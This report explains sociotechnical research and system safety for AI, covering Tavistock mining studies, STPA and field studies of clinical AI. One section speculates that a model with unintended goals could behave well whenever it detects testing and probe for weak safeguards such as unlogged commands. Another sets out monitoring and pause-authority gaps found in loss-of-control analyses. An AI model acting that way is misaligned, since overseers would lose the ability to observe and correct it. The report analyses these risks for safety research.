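# Sociotechnical research and AI safety: what it studies and how it can inform technical work

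## What sociotechnical research on AI is

Sociotechnical research on AI studies AI systems together with the people, organisations and rules around them. Researchers watch staff work with new tools, interview people whom a system has assessed, run trials in offices and clinics, and reconstruct accidents. Much technical work on AI safety concentrates on what a model has learned, what it can do, and how to keep it from doing harm. Sociotechnical researchers more often start from an outcome, such as a missed diagnosis or a wrongly refused benefit, and trace everything that contributed to it. The sociotechnical approach began around 1950 with research in British coal mines.

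### The coal-mine study

After the Second World War, Britain needed cheap coal, and its newly nationalised mines were adding machinery without a matching gain in output. Men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent, as Eric Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Trist was a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. In 1951, he and Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a fellowship there, published a paper on what the "longwall" method of mining had done to the men who used it.

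Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug coal from a short face and did every job itself. The longwall method put machinery along one very long face and split the work over three shifts, so no team saw all of it. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode on the paper, lists the results as poor morale, infighting and blame, and growing resistance among workers.

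A later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, shows the mechanism in detail. It compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. The cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not worry about coal they left for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the next shift. The mine paid for the extra work that groups made for one another, so nobody had much reason to prevent it, and it took up a quarter of all time at the face. On the second face, 41 men had formed a single team with one shared pay note. They rotated jobs and shifts by their own rules, and when they finished one task early they went on to the next.

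The single team lost 8.2 per cent of its shifts to absence, compared with 20.0 per cent on the conventional face. Absence after accidents was 3.2 per cent for the team and 6.8 per cent on the conventional face. The team produced 95 per cent of the output the researchers thought its face could yield, while the conventional groups produced 67 per cent.

The comparison covered only two coal faces, and their conditions differed. The single team had thicker coal, so the researchers compared each face with its own estimated potential. The conventional face had worse haulage, and the 67 per cent figure is not adjusted for this. Pay differed along with the division of labour, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of shared pay from that of shared tasks.

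Retellings tend to give the Tavistock researchers too much credit. Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* says that a mine owner was the Tavistock's client and that the researchers worked out how to repair the damage from his new machines. In Trist's own account, Bamforth revisited the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and found the repair already under way. Miners in a new seam had proposed self-managing groups, an area manager had agreed, and the seam had few accidents and high output.

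Machinery did not break up the groups everywhere. According to Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, British miners' groups kept their autonomy through new technologies and new pay systems, until full automation arrived with surveillance built in. In both accounts, the machinery and the arrangements that managers and miners made around it mattered.

### What the word means

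Trist proposed treating a workplace as both its people and its equipment, with output and job satisfaction depending on how well the two fitted each other. The modern definition is wider. A sociotechnical system is the set of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome, and nobody can understand it by studying the parts separately. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) adds the idea of joint optimisation, which means adjusting the social and technical parts together. The engineers who laid out the longwall instead settled the machinery first and left the men to fit in.

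This claim is stronger than the truism that technology affects society. If it is right, judging whether a diagnostic model is safe requires knowing its accuracy and also who reads its output, how much time they have, and what happens to them if they overrule it.

The term has spread from studies of mining through management studies, computing and the sociology of science, and its meaning has become less precise. The US standards agency NIST wrote in 2023 that AI systems are "inherently socio-technical in nature", and AI companies use the word for some of their own research. Chen and Metcalf object that many people now treat it as a synonym for "ethical", or as a label for whatever seems too messy to engineer. They insist that it refers to a method of observation, and that using the method doesn't commit anyone to a particular set of causes.

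Sociotechnical researchers disagree about how much technical work can contribute. Chen and Metcalf call their approach a complement to technical analysis, which is still the way to find out whether the code works. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, goes further and argues that no specific technical fix can make AI safe, because safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, organisations and incentives. System safety, an older engineering discipline, reached a similar view by studying accidents. The mining evidence supports Chen and Metcalf's milder position, since it shows that similar equipment can give very different results in different hands, but not that better equipment would have made no difference.

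### Neighbouring fields

Work in AI ethics concerns which values a system ought to respect, and much of it consists of principles. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, reviewed 18 papers of such guidelines and sorted their contents into eight groups, including transparency, fairness, autonomy and privacy. He then compared them with the rules of thumb that sociotechnical designers use. The difference is clearest for transparency. Under a typical guideline, an AI system should be explainable. Herrmann also wants colleagues to help explain it, which makes explanation partly the organisation's job, and he wants workers to be able to see which of their colleagues' contributions came from an AI.

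Human-computer interaction is the field closest to sociotechnical research, and its researchers adopted the word "sociotechnical" decades ago. A typical study in that field examines a person using an interface, while a sociotechnical study of the same tool would also examine the shift pattern, the manager's targets and the people who never use the tool but are affected by its results. AI policy is about which rules to make. Legislators can use sociotechnical research to learn what effects a rule had in a hospital or a benefits office, but not to determine which trade-off they should prefer.

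These areas overlap. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and 77 of them identified with more than one area. As their main area, 32 gave technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative, meaning philosophical work on values.

### Who does the research, and how

Sociologists of organisations study how companies and public agencies make decisions and divide up work. Scholars of science and technology studies examine how social groups shape a technology while it is still developing. A classic study in that field attributes the survival of some early bicycle designs and the failure of others partly to the dispute over whether women should ride. Human-factors and safety scientists come from engineering psychology, ergonomics and accident analysis. Economists have joined more recently, mostly with trials that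 give an AI tool to some workers and not to others.

Each group has favourite methods, and the methods answer different questions.

| Method | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork: weeks or months of watching people at work | How staff really use a tool, including workarounds that nobody planned | The site may be unusual, and the work is slow |
| Interviews | Why people acted as they did, and what a harm was like to live through | Memory is unreliable, and thirty people cannot give a rate for thousands |
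| Surveys | How common an opinion or a reported habit is | People's reports of their behaviour can differ from the behaviour |
| Laboratory experiments | Whether one change causes another when all else stays fixed | Volunteers with little at stake may not act like professionals on a night shift |
| Randomised field trials | Whether a tool changes results in real work, and by how much | Expensive; an average can hide the people who lost out |
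| Audits: test cases fed to a system, or checks of its past decisions | Patterns of error, for instance between groups of people | Little about what staff then do with the output |
| Accident investigation | How several small failures combined into a large one | Covers only what went wrong, with hindsight and no comparison group |

The researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed preferred field studies to laboratory ones, which suggests that they value realism more than control. One interviewee estimated that field research can take ten times the effort for a smaller study. Another pointed out that developers update models too often for anyone to test every version on people. By the time a field trial's results are published, the developer may have already replaced the model. The trial's findings about the workplace can still hold for later models, but researchers have to justify applying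 them.

### What "AI safety" covers

People use the term "AI safety" in at least two ways. The narrower usage refers to advanced systems that escape human control. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) traces the history behind this usage and describes three fields that formed around different fears: extinction in the field that called itself AI safety, inequality in fair machine learning, and accidents in research on robots and other machines that work alongside people. Researchers in each field formalized their concern in different mathematical terms.

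In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the wider usage. They define a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The field then includes bias, invasion of privacy and misinformation, alongside AI-assisted terrorism and autonomous systems that pursue goals of their own. They concede that many safety researchers and organisations do not use the term this way. They defend their definition on practical grounds, arguing that a field's borders determine who reads whom, who gets funding and whom governments consult, so an arbitrary border leads people to overlook useful work.

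Other sources define "safety" differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. It notes that the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, tends to use "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes. Under that definition, nobody can say a system is safe without knowing its intended use, because a school and a hospital tolerate different harms.

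This report uses "AI safety" in the wide sense, which runs from present harms to loss of control and includes misuse. This sense suits sociotechnical questions best because the same weak points can matter at both ends of the range. A tired reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends is a problem in a benefits office, and would also be one in a laboratory that relies on human approval to restrain a powerful AI agent. "Technical safety work" means the part of AI safety that consists of research and engineering on models and their safeguards: training, evaluation, monitoring and interface design.

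However, a broad definition does not show that findings from one part of the field apply to another. A future model might try to deceive the people using it, which the software that caseworkers use in a benefits office does not do. Anyone who applies a lesson from the benefits office to laboratory research therefore has to argue each time that it still holds.

### Five ways a finding can change technical work

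Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to rank emergency calls by urgency, and a researcher spends two months in the control room. She discovers that the model learned from past dispatchers' rankings, and that on busy nights those dispatchers ranked calls as less urgent because no ambulance was free. The model therefore learned to rank calls partly by how busy the service was instead of by how ill the callers were. Her finding could change the engineers' work in five ways.

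1. **The training target.** The engineers retrain the model to predict the patient's condition when the crew arrives, and drop the old rankings.
2. **The test.** They keep the model but score it against that condition, with busy nights counted separately.
3. **The safeguard.** They redesign the screen so that a dispatcher enters a judgement before seeing the model's.
4. **The research priorities.** The developer moves staff from a larger model to the dull job of linking calls to hospital records.
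5. **The decision to deploy.** The service takes the model out of the control room, or never puts it there.

A single finding can take effect in several of these ways, some of which are more demanding for a developer than others. A new test can leave the product unchanged unless the product fails it, whereas a developer that withdraws a product loses the sale.

### When a change counts as documented

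Researchers often write that a finding "has implications for" the design of AI, meaning that it should affect the design. Showing that it did requires knowing what the engineers did before and after the finding, what record links the change to it, and where the finding came from. The record might be a published explanation, a change log, internal minutes or testimony from the people who decided. The finding might come from academic research, a company's own data or a public failure. The source matters because it is easy to credit a study with a change that a scandal forced.

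The founding studies do badly by this standard. Trist reports that self-managing groups in the Durham coalfield produced 25 per cent more coal than a comparison face, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. The Tavistock team sent its report to the National Coal Board in 1958. The Board did not dispute the findings, but it was busy closing pits and keeping the union on its side, and it did not act on the findings.

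In the East Midlands, the Tavistock researchers judged several layers of mine management superfluous, and those layers were eventually removed. Trist takes this as a sign of what sociotechnical ideas could do for a whole organisation, but he cites no decision that links their removal to the research.

The best case comes from a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India. In 1953 the Tavistock researcher A. K. Rice suggested that a group of workers might take charge of a group of looms. The workers returned the next day with their own scheme, and management let them try it. Trist reports that the automatic loom sheds still worked that way more than two decades later. Rice's suggestion clearly led to a change in how the work was organised, but the looms stayed the same, so even this success is not a documented change in technical work.

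A more recent example comes from explainable AI, a field that builds tools to show users why a model gave its answer. As Bo and colleagues recount, engineers in the field assumed that these explanations would help people work with AI, until experiments found that they can lead people to rely too much on a model and make worse decisions. The findings undercut that assumption, but they would count as a documented change only once a developer had redesigned or dropped an explanation feature and recorded that the experiments were the reason.

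The test is strict and will miss some real influence. Companies seldom publish their reasons for a design decision, and an engineer may act on an idea from a talk without recording the source. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a finding had no effect, especially inside a private company.

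## Safety as a property of whole systems, not of models alone

The Tavistock researchers studied workplaces that were already running, but engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants need to find dangerous arrangements before they kill someone. To do this, engineers developed the discipline of system safety, starting in aerospace in the 1950s. It treats accidents as the result of how a whole system is structured and controlled, with a broken part as only one possible cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, reworked the discipline for systems that rely heavily on software in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and most people who apply system safety to AI use her vocabulary.

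### Leveson's vocabulary

Leveson defines an accident as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The loss may be death, injury, wrecked equipment, a failed mission, or lost money or information. Safety is the absence of accidents. A hazard is a system state that, combined with worst-case conditions in the system's environment, will lead to a loss.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, illustrates the difference between a hazard and a loss. The hazard was sailing with the bow doors open, and the loss was the lives of 193 passengers and crew. A hazard does not always lead to an accident. A sister ship had once sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived without incident. Safety engineers concentrate on hazards because a shipping company can make sure the doors are shut but cannot control the sea.

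Several ordinary decisions led to the open doors and the capsizing. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light. The harbour ramp did not reach the upper car deck, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks, which lowered the bow. The car deck had no dividing walls, which made loading easy but let the water run to one side. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable each made sensible decisions with the information they had, but they did not know how their decisions affected one another.

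Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be found in any one of them alone. In an AI example from *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025), a very reliable AI system and a group of untrained, inattentive operators can together produce a culture of complacency that nobody planned.

Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A reliable part can still be unsafe. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, they gave off stray signals, as the engineers expected. The software interpreted those signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their requirements.

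An unreliable part can also be safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. A wrong forecast may cost an airline money, but crews update it with live measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

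Sociologists and engineers disagree about whether design can eliminate such interactions. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow formulated his theory of "normal accidents", which concerns systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot follow as they happen. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event sets off the next with too little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that in systems with both, small failures will sometimes spread before people understand them, and that extra safety devices add to the complexity. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from these properties of the system, even if they are rare.

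Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and coupling raise risk and that backups can fail, as the space shuttle Challenger's second seal did along with its first. But they reject Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in certain industries. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, yet airliners crash very rarely and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mines and oil refineries, which he placed lower, have poor safety records. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow was wrong to classify whole industries, because coupling depends on how a particular system is designed. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

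The nuclear weapons evidence is weak, because six decades without an accidental detonation is too short a period to judge the risk of an event that might happen once in several centuries. Aviation is better evidence. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) reports that accident rates have fallen since peaking in the 1970s, while the number of flights grew. However, she credits this partly to slow, conservative changes in design, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. *Unsafe at any AUC* is closer to Perrow, and argues that organisations can improve safety but never solve it, and have to keep working at it.

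The dispute affects what a developer should do with an AI agent that changes live code faster than anyone can read it. On Perrow's view, this may be a system that nobody should run. Leveson would treat the tight coupling as a design choice, and the developer could loosen it by queuing changes for review, though they would then take effect more slowly.

### Why a model test cannot establish safety

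Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applied Leveson's ideas to AI in a book chapter and again in his February 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report, which was written by 96 experts. Dobbe objects to the report's definition of a system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs" because it locates safety in outputs rather than in the whole sociotechnical system. His argument has four premises.

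1. Whether an output leads to a loss depends on who receives it and what they do with it.
2. A model test compares outputs with a requirement, so it measures reliability.
3. Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
4. Many of the conditions that turn an output into a loss lie outside the model, and a model test leaves them out.

It follows that testing a model cannot, on its own, establish that a system is safe.

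*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) supports the fourth premise by comparing three problems from a well-known technical list with real cases. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its software could not recognise, killing the driver. He could have overridden the system at any moment, a property that technical researchers call safe interruptibility. US investigators named overreliance on automation among the main causes and found that the car's way of checking on its driver did not keep him engaged. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had a system for monitoring its test drivers, but managers rarely used it.

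Raji and Dobbe's third case is an IBM Watson tool for cancer treatment, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool relied on guidelines and journal articles. The guidelines for lung cancer then changed because of a new drug, based on a trial with only four lung cancer patients. Four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient.

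In both crashes, the company had a safeguard that should have worked but did little in practice. But the cars' software also failed to detect what was in front of them, and better detection might have saved both lives. Raji and Dobbe argue that the lack of adequate safety measures matters more, because the cars were in effect trial products that everyone expected to fail. Watson's problem was also partly technical, since a test against real patient records could have exposed it. The cases support Dobbe's conclusion that model tests are insufficient, but they do not show that model quality matters little.

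Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and this affects each premise differently.

The safety of most outputs depends on how they are used. A standard drug dose is harmless in a pharmacology exam but dangerous in a prescription for someone with failing kidneys. A few outputs, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, are dangerous almost anywhere, so testing whether a model produces them comes close to testing its safety. Model tests can also rule out some dangers. If a model cannot write a working cyberattack even when testers try hard enough to draw the ability out, a careless company cannot cause harm by letting it write one.

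Leveson's definition of failure strengthens the claim that tests measure only reliability. Under that definition, a system fails only when it doesn't meet a requirement that somebody has specified or assumed. Developers write some general requirements, such as refusing to help build weapons, and can test for them. For everything else, testers choose a sample of tasks, and the score describes performance on that sample.

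Reliability and safety are distinct, but the distinction can mislead in practice because a model's reliability matters more when there are fewer other checks around it. For example, when someone at home asks a chatbot whether two medicines can be taken together, there may be no pharmacist or other second check, so safety depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy.

Conditions outside the model are even harder to test for when the developer does not know what they will be. Dobbe quotes the International AI Safety Report's acknowledgment that assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. He also cites what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. No physical material limits what software can do, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should do or should never do. Selling one model to thousands of companies also separates the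 people who built it from those who know where it will run.

Dobbe ends by calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He is right if the phrase means a model that somebody has certified for every possible use. But if a hospital restricts a general-purpose model to one task, with known inputs and a known reader of its output, it can analyse the resulting system. Dobbe would often prefer a simpler model for that task, because engineers can understand it better.

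### STPA, step by step

Leveson's method for such an analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In a hypothetical case, a hospital installs an assistant, based on a general-purpose model, that reads a patient's record and drafts the prescription for the medicines they will take home. A doctor checks and signs the draft.

The analysts begin with the losses that the hospital and its patients refuse to accept. Medicine injures or kills a patient, an illness goes untreated, private information reaches a stranger, or the hospital wastes beds. They then look for hazards that could lead to these losses:

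- a patient goes home with a medicine that is unsafe for them;
- a patient goes home without a medicine they need;
- one patient's details appear in another's prescription;
- a patient who is fit to leave stays in a bed waiting for paperwork.

The analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, for example that no patient may leave with a medicine that is unsafe for them. They also set a boundary around the part of the process the hospital controls, which here runs from the decision to discharge the patient to the pharmacy counter. The patient's home lies outside that boundary, so the analysts assume the worst case there, in which the patient takes every pill as the label says and nobody notices a mistake.

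Next they draw the control structure, which shows commands going down and information coming back up. At the top, the hospital's medicines committee decides which wards may use the assistant and receives monthly incident reports. The supplier decides which version of the model runs and receives crash reports. The ward manager tells doctors to discharge patients before noon and sees the discharge times. The doctor can authorise, change or reject each medicine, and sees the draft and any parts of the record she opens. The pharmacist can hold a prescription but sees only the signed version. The assistant has no authority over anyone, but it determines what the doctor reads first.

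The analysts then go through every command and ask how it could become unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes much the same ones for a robot used in breast imaging. The table applies the four ways to one command, the doctor's authorisation of a medicine.

| How the command becomes unsafe | In the invented hospital |
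|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The doctor rejects a muddled draft and forgets to add the patient's blood thinner by hand |
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | She authorises a blood-pressure drug that the team stopped that morning because of kidney damage |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She authorises potassium tablets at nine, and a blood test at eleven shows that the patient's potassium is already too high |
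| It lasts too long or stops too soon | She authorises a two-week steroid course with no end date, and it becomes a repeat prescription |

In the last step, the analysts ask why a competent doctor would do any of this. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things any controller needs: a goal, the power to act, a view of the current state of the process, and a correct model of how it works. In the case of the stopped blood-pressure drug, the doctor has the goal and the power, but she lacks a view of the current state. The assistant reads a copy of the record made at midnight, so the draft still includes the drug, and she has no sign that anything has changed. Her model of the tool is also wrong, because she assumes that "from the patient's record" on the screen means the live record. She has nine patients to discharge before noon, and the pharmacist assumes she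 has checked. Doctors on other wards who noticed similar errors corrected them by hand and told nobody, so the supplier has never heard of the problem.

No part has failed. The assistant summarised the record it received and might score very well on a test using complete records from past patients.

The analysts can now write design requirements. Leveson ranks safety measures, with eliminating the hazard first and limiting the damage last. In that order, the hospital could require the following:

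- The assistant reads the live record and produces no draft when the connection is down.
- The doctor cannot authorise a medicine while a relevant blood test is outstanding, unless she records a reason. Every short course needs an end date.
- The pharmacist's screen shows the medicines that the team stopped during the stay beside those on the prescription.
- A nurse phones patients on high-risk medicines within two days.

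The analysis also points to missing feedback and authority. The supplier should receive the doctors' corrections, and a named pharmacist should be able to switch the assistant off. The model's testers can also add a case in which a record changed an hour earlier.

Requirements can conflict. Waiting for blood results prevents the potassium error but keeps patients in bed longer, so the hospital has to decide how much delay it will accept. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut when the train is not at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency.

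### What STPA has found in AI systems

Studies of AI systems have found kinds of hazards that model tests do not cover. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would provide, with one team testing a model and another analysing the system that uses it.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the hazard analysis method STPA to image generators, an insulin-dosing system and a Dutch tool meant to warn of sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. In the sepsis case, they noted that the data team might pick input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. A model trained on those variables could score well on past patients and still give no early warning. They also found that feedback was missing between the people who assemble a dataset and those who later train a model on it. A score on held-out data from the same source would not reveal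 either problem. They identified these hazards by reasoning, with help from developers, not from observed accidents.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards it lists include an unlogged call to the model, an analysis with an undisclosed mix of two model versions, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. These hazards arise from the software and staff around the model, and would remain even with a better model.

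*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to advanced AI. It applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, pieced together from public documents, that uses coding agents on its own software. One of these methods, STECA, looks for gaps in a written plan of who controls what, and it revealed about 50. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but they do not name who has the authority to pause the system or who writes the policies that the access controls enforce. They also name nobody who can narrow a deployment, although they name someone who can widen it. Monitoring with a 30-minute delay may also be too slow for a fast-moving agent. The STPA analysis found more generally that a sound command can become useless if it arrives late.

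These are gaps in what companies publish, and a company may have filled them internally. Carlucci and colleagues also say that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards.

STPA also gives no probabilities, which makes it hard to decide which hazards to fix first. Flehmig and colleagues try to bring social factors into the usual calculation. It describes risk as a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*. They multiply this by a number for "socio-technical alignment", or STA:

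R = STA × {⟨scenario, *f*, *c*⟩}

The STA factor runs from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 means the technology, its operators and the organisation fit together well and lower the risk, and a value above 1 means they raise it. In one example, a hydrogen refuelling station adds monitors to its AI leak detector. Analysts using the usual calculation would typically lower their estimate of the station's risk because fewer leaks go unnoticed, and could easily overlook whether the operators are trained to respond. STA requires analysts to consider that training, but there is no agreed way to measure the factor, and its upper limit of 2 was chosen rather than derived from evidence.

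None of this work has yet led to a documented change in how a developer builds or tests AI. Mylius found that companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. He also reports a pilot at Google, which concerned the reliability of its services rather than AI. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", though they made that estimate with hindsight.

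### When the model has goals of its own

The main objection to system safety from researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI is that a future model might wait to misbehave until nobody was checking it. This could happen if training had left the model with goals its developers did not intend and it were capable enough to plan accordingly. The signals from the Mars lander's legs, by contrast, did not depend on whether anyone was checking them.

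Controlling a process requires being able to observe it and understanding correctly how it works. An AI model that pursued its own goals could behave well whenever it detected a test, so its overseers would be able to do neither. It could also search for weak safeguards, such as a command that nobody logs, whereas ordinary faults occur regardless of where safeguards are weak. Each new safeguard would help only until the model found a way around it, and how long that took would depend on the model's abilities. Beyond some level of ability, reviewers and approvals might not be enough, however they were arranged. Safety researchers would then need to understand or change the model itself, because its internal properties would limit what any surrounding control could achieve.

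*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) advocates STPA for analyzing loss of control of AI, but acknowledges limits. Its framework does not address alignment, the work of giving a model the goals its developers intend. The paper also calls the framework's use on AI with human-level or greater abilities an open question, on which there can be no evidence yet.

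System safety analysis can still account for deception. In STPA, analysts ask what happens when a controller's picture of the process is wrong, whatever the cause, and deception can be one of those causes. Barrett and colleagues point out that the method works for security as well as safety. People also decide how to train a model, which tests to run and whether a worrying result will delay its release. Leveson notes that the surest way to enforce a constraint may be not to build or operate the system at all. A company can take that option only if someone has the authority to choose it, and Carlucci and colleagues found that this authority was among the gaps in the public record.

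The objection explains why an arrangement that is safe with one model can be unsafe with the next, even when no person or rule has changed, while system safety explains why two companies with the same model can have different accidents. Both views are needed to check for one hazard on Carlucci and colleagues' list, safeguards that do not match the deployed model's actual abilities. Finding a mismatch requires testing the model, but model tests can't show whether the safeguards are still in use. For today's models, which people can still stop, the system view explains more about accidents. If models become able to outwit their overseers, the objection will become the better explanation.

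### Gradual disempowerment

Both views are harder to apply when nothing malfunctions. One example is gradual disempowerment, which Barrett and colleagues describe as a very slow loss of human power through society's growing dependence on AI. Kulveit and others (2025) are among those who warn of it.

In a hypothetical country, ministries use AI to draft rules, banks use it to decide on loans, and companies use it to hire. Over twenty years, every system does what its owner asked and saves money, and no model deceives anyone. By the end, few officials can do the work themselves, and when voters want a different policy, nobody knows how to redirect the systems that carry out policy.

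Researchers who work only on models would find little to fix in this case, because each model already serves its user. System safety better explains how this happened. As at Zeebrugge, each decision made sense to the people who made it. Dobbe also cites the safety scientist Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems under pressure to save money tend to drift towards higher risk, and that this drift is predictable.

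STPA needs a controller who can enforce a constraint, and it is hard to identify one for a whole society. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not yet fully cover systems with no single controller. Carlucci and colleagues draw their boundary around the AI company and treat society as a separate stakeholder above it. An analyst could put a parliament at the top of the diagram, but its members might depend on the same AI systems for information.

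People would also have to agree on what counts as a loss. If the citizens of the imagined country are richer and healthier than before, some will say they have lost nothing, while others will regard the loss of control as a harm in itself. STPA requires analysts to write down the losses before they begin, and they cannot settle this disagreement through engineering.

Gradual disempowerment is a forecast, so there is no accident to investigate. An analyst would have to choose warning signs in advance, such as how many automated decisions officials can still reverse and how long each reversal takes.

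## What changes when a model enters a workplace

Some researchers have followed models into clinics and welfare offices to record what staff did with them. In one case, the model was as accurate as its developers had promised, but the work around it still went badly. The usual terms for what developers overlook in such places come from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). In computing, abstraction means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Writing about attempts to build models that treat groups of people fairly, Selbst and colleagues argue that engineers who abstract away the social setting lose information they need, and they name five "traps" that result.

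### Five abstraction traps

Their main example is a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. US judges see the score before deciding whether to release the defendant until trial.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which a social standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. A developer may guarantee that a score given to judges, used with certain thresholds, will keep racial disparity below a stated level. If judges follow the score only some of the time, or overrule it more often for one group, the guarantee can fail even though the model has not changed. Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand is a medical example of this trap.

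The portability trap is the assumption that a tool designed for one setting will work in another. Programmers learn to value code that runs anywhere, but what fairness requires can differ even between two courts in the same country. Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals installed, shows that the same problem arises between hospitals.

Developers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept. Under US law, for example, whether a decision is legal can depend on the reason for it. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason can be legal, even though the outcome is the same. People also disagree about what fairness requires, and they cannot settle that disagreement with mathematics. Amsterdam's welfare office had to choose between competing definitions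 of fairness.

The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a new tool will change the behaviour and values of the people in a workplace. A judge given a risk score may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. Judges may also come to care most about preventing reoffending when they sentence, because the other purposes of punishment have no score. At Duke University Hospital, a sepsis tool changed who gave advice to whom.

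The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. A designer who starts from a model and gradually takes more of its surroundings into account never has to ask whether anyone should build it, which is the question welfare recipients in Amsterdam asked.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that engineers include at least one social element in the system they study, such as the judge's response, and state which elements a fairness guarantee covers. They do not expect engineers to model all of society. Their argument rests on examples and older social research, so evidence from real deployments is needed to show whether the traps matter in practice.

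### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to respond. A Google model could grade a photograph in under ten minutes with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

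For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) spent eight months visiting 11 clinics that were trying the system, where they observed and interviewed nurses. A separate study of the model's accuracy ran at the same time.

The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. A patient whose image failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said a slow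 connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

The threshold made sense for a system consisting only of a photograph and a grade, because a model misses less disease if it gives no grade when it would otherwise have to guess. But each time it gave no grade, the patient might have to make a journey and lose a day's work. One benefit of the tool was that nurses could refer a patient with a positive result straight away.

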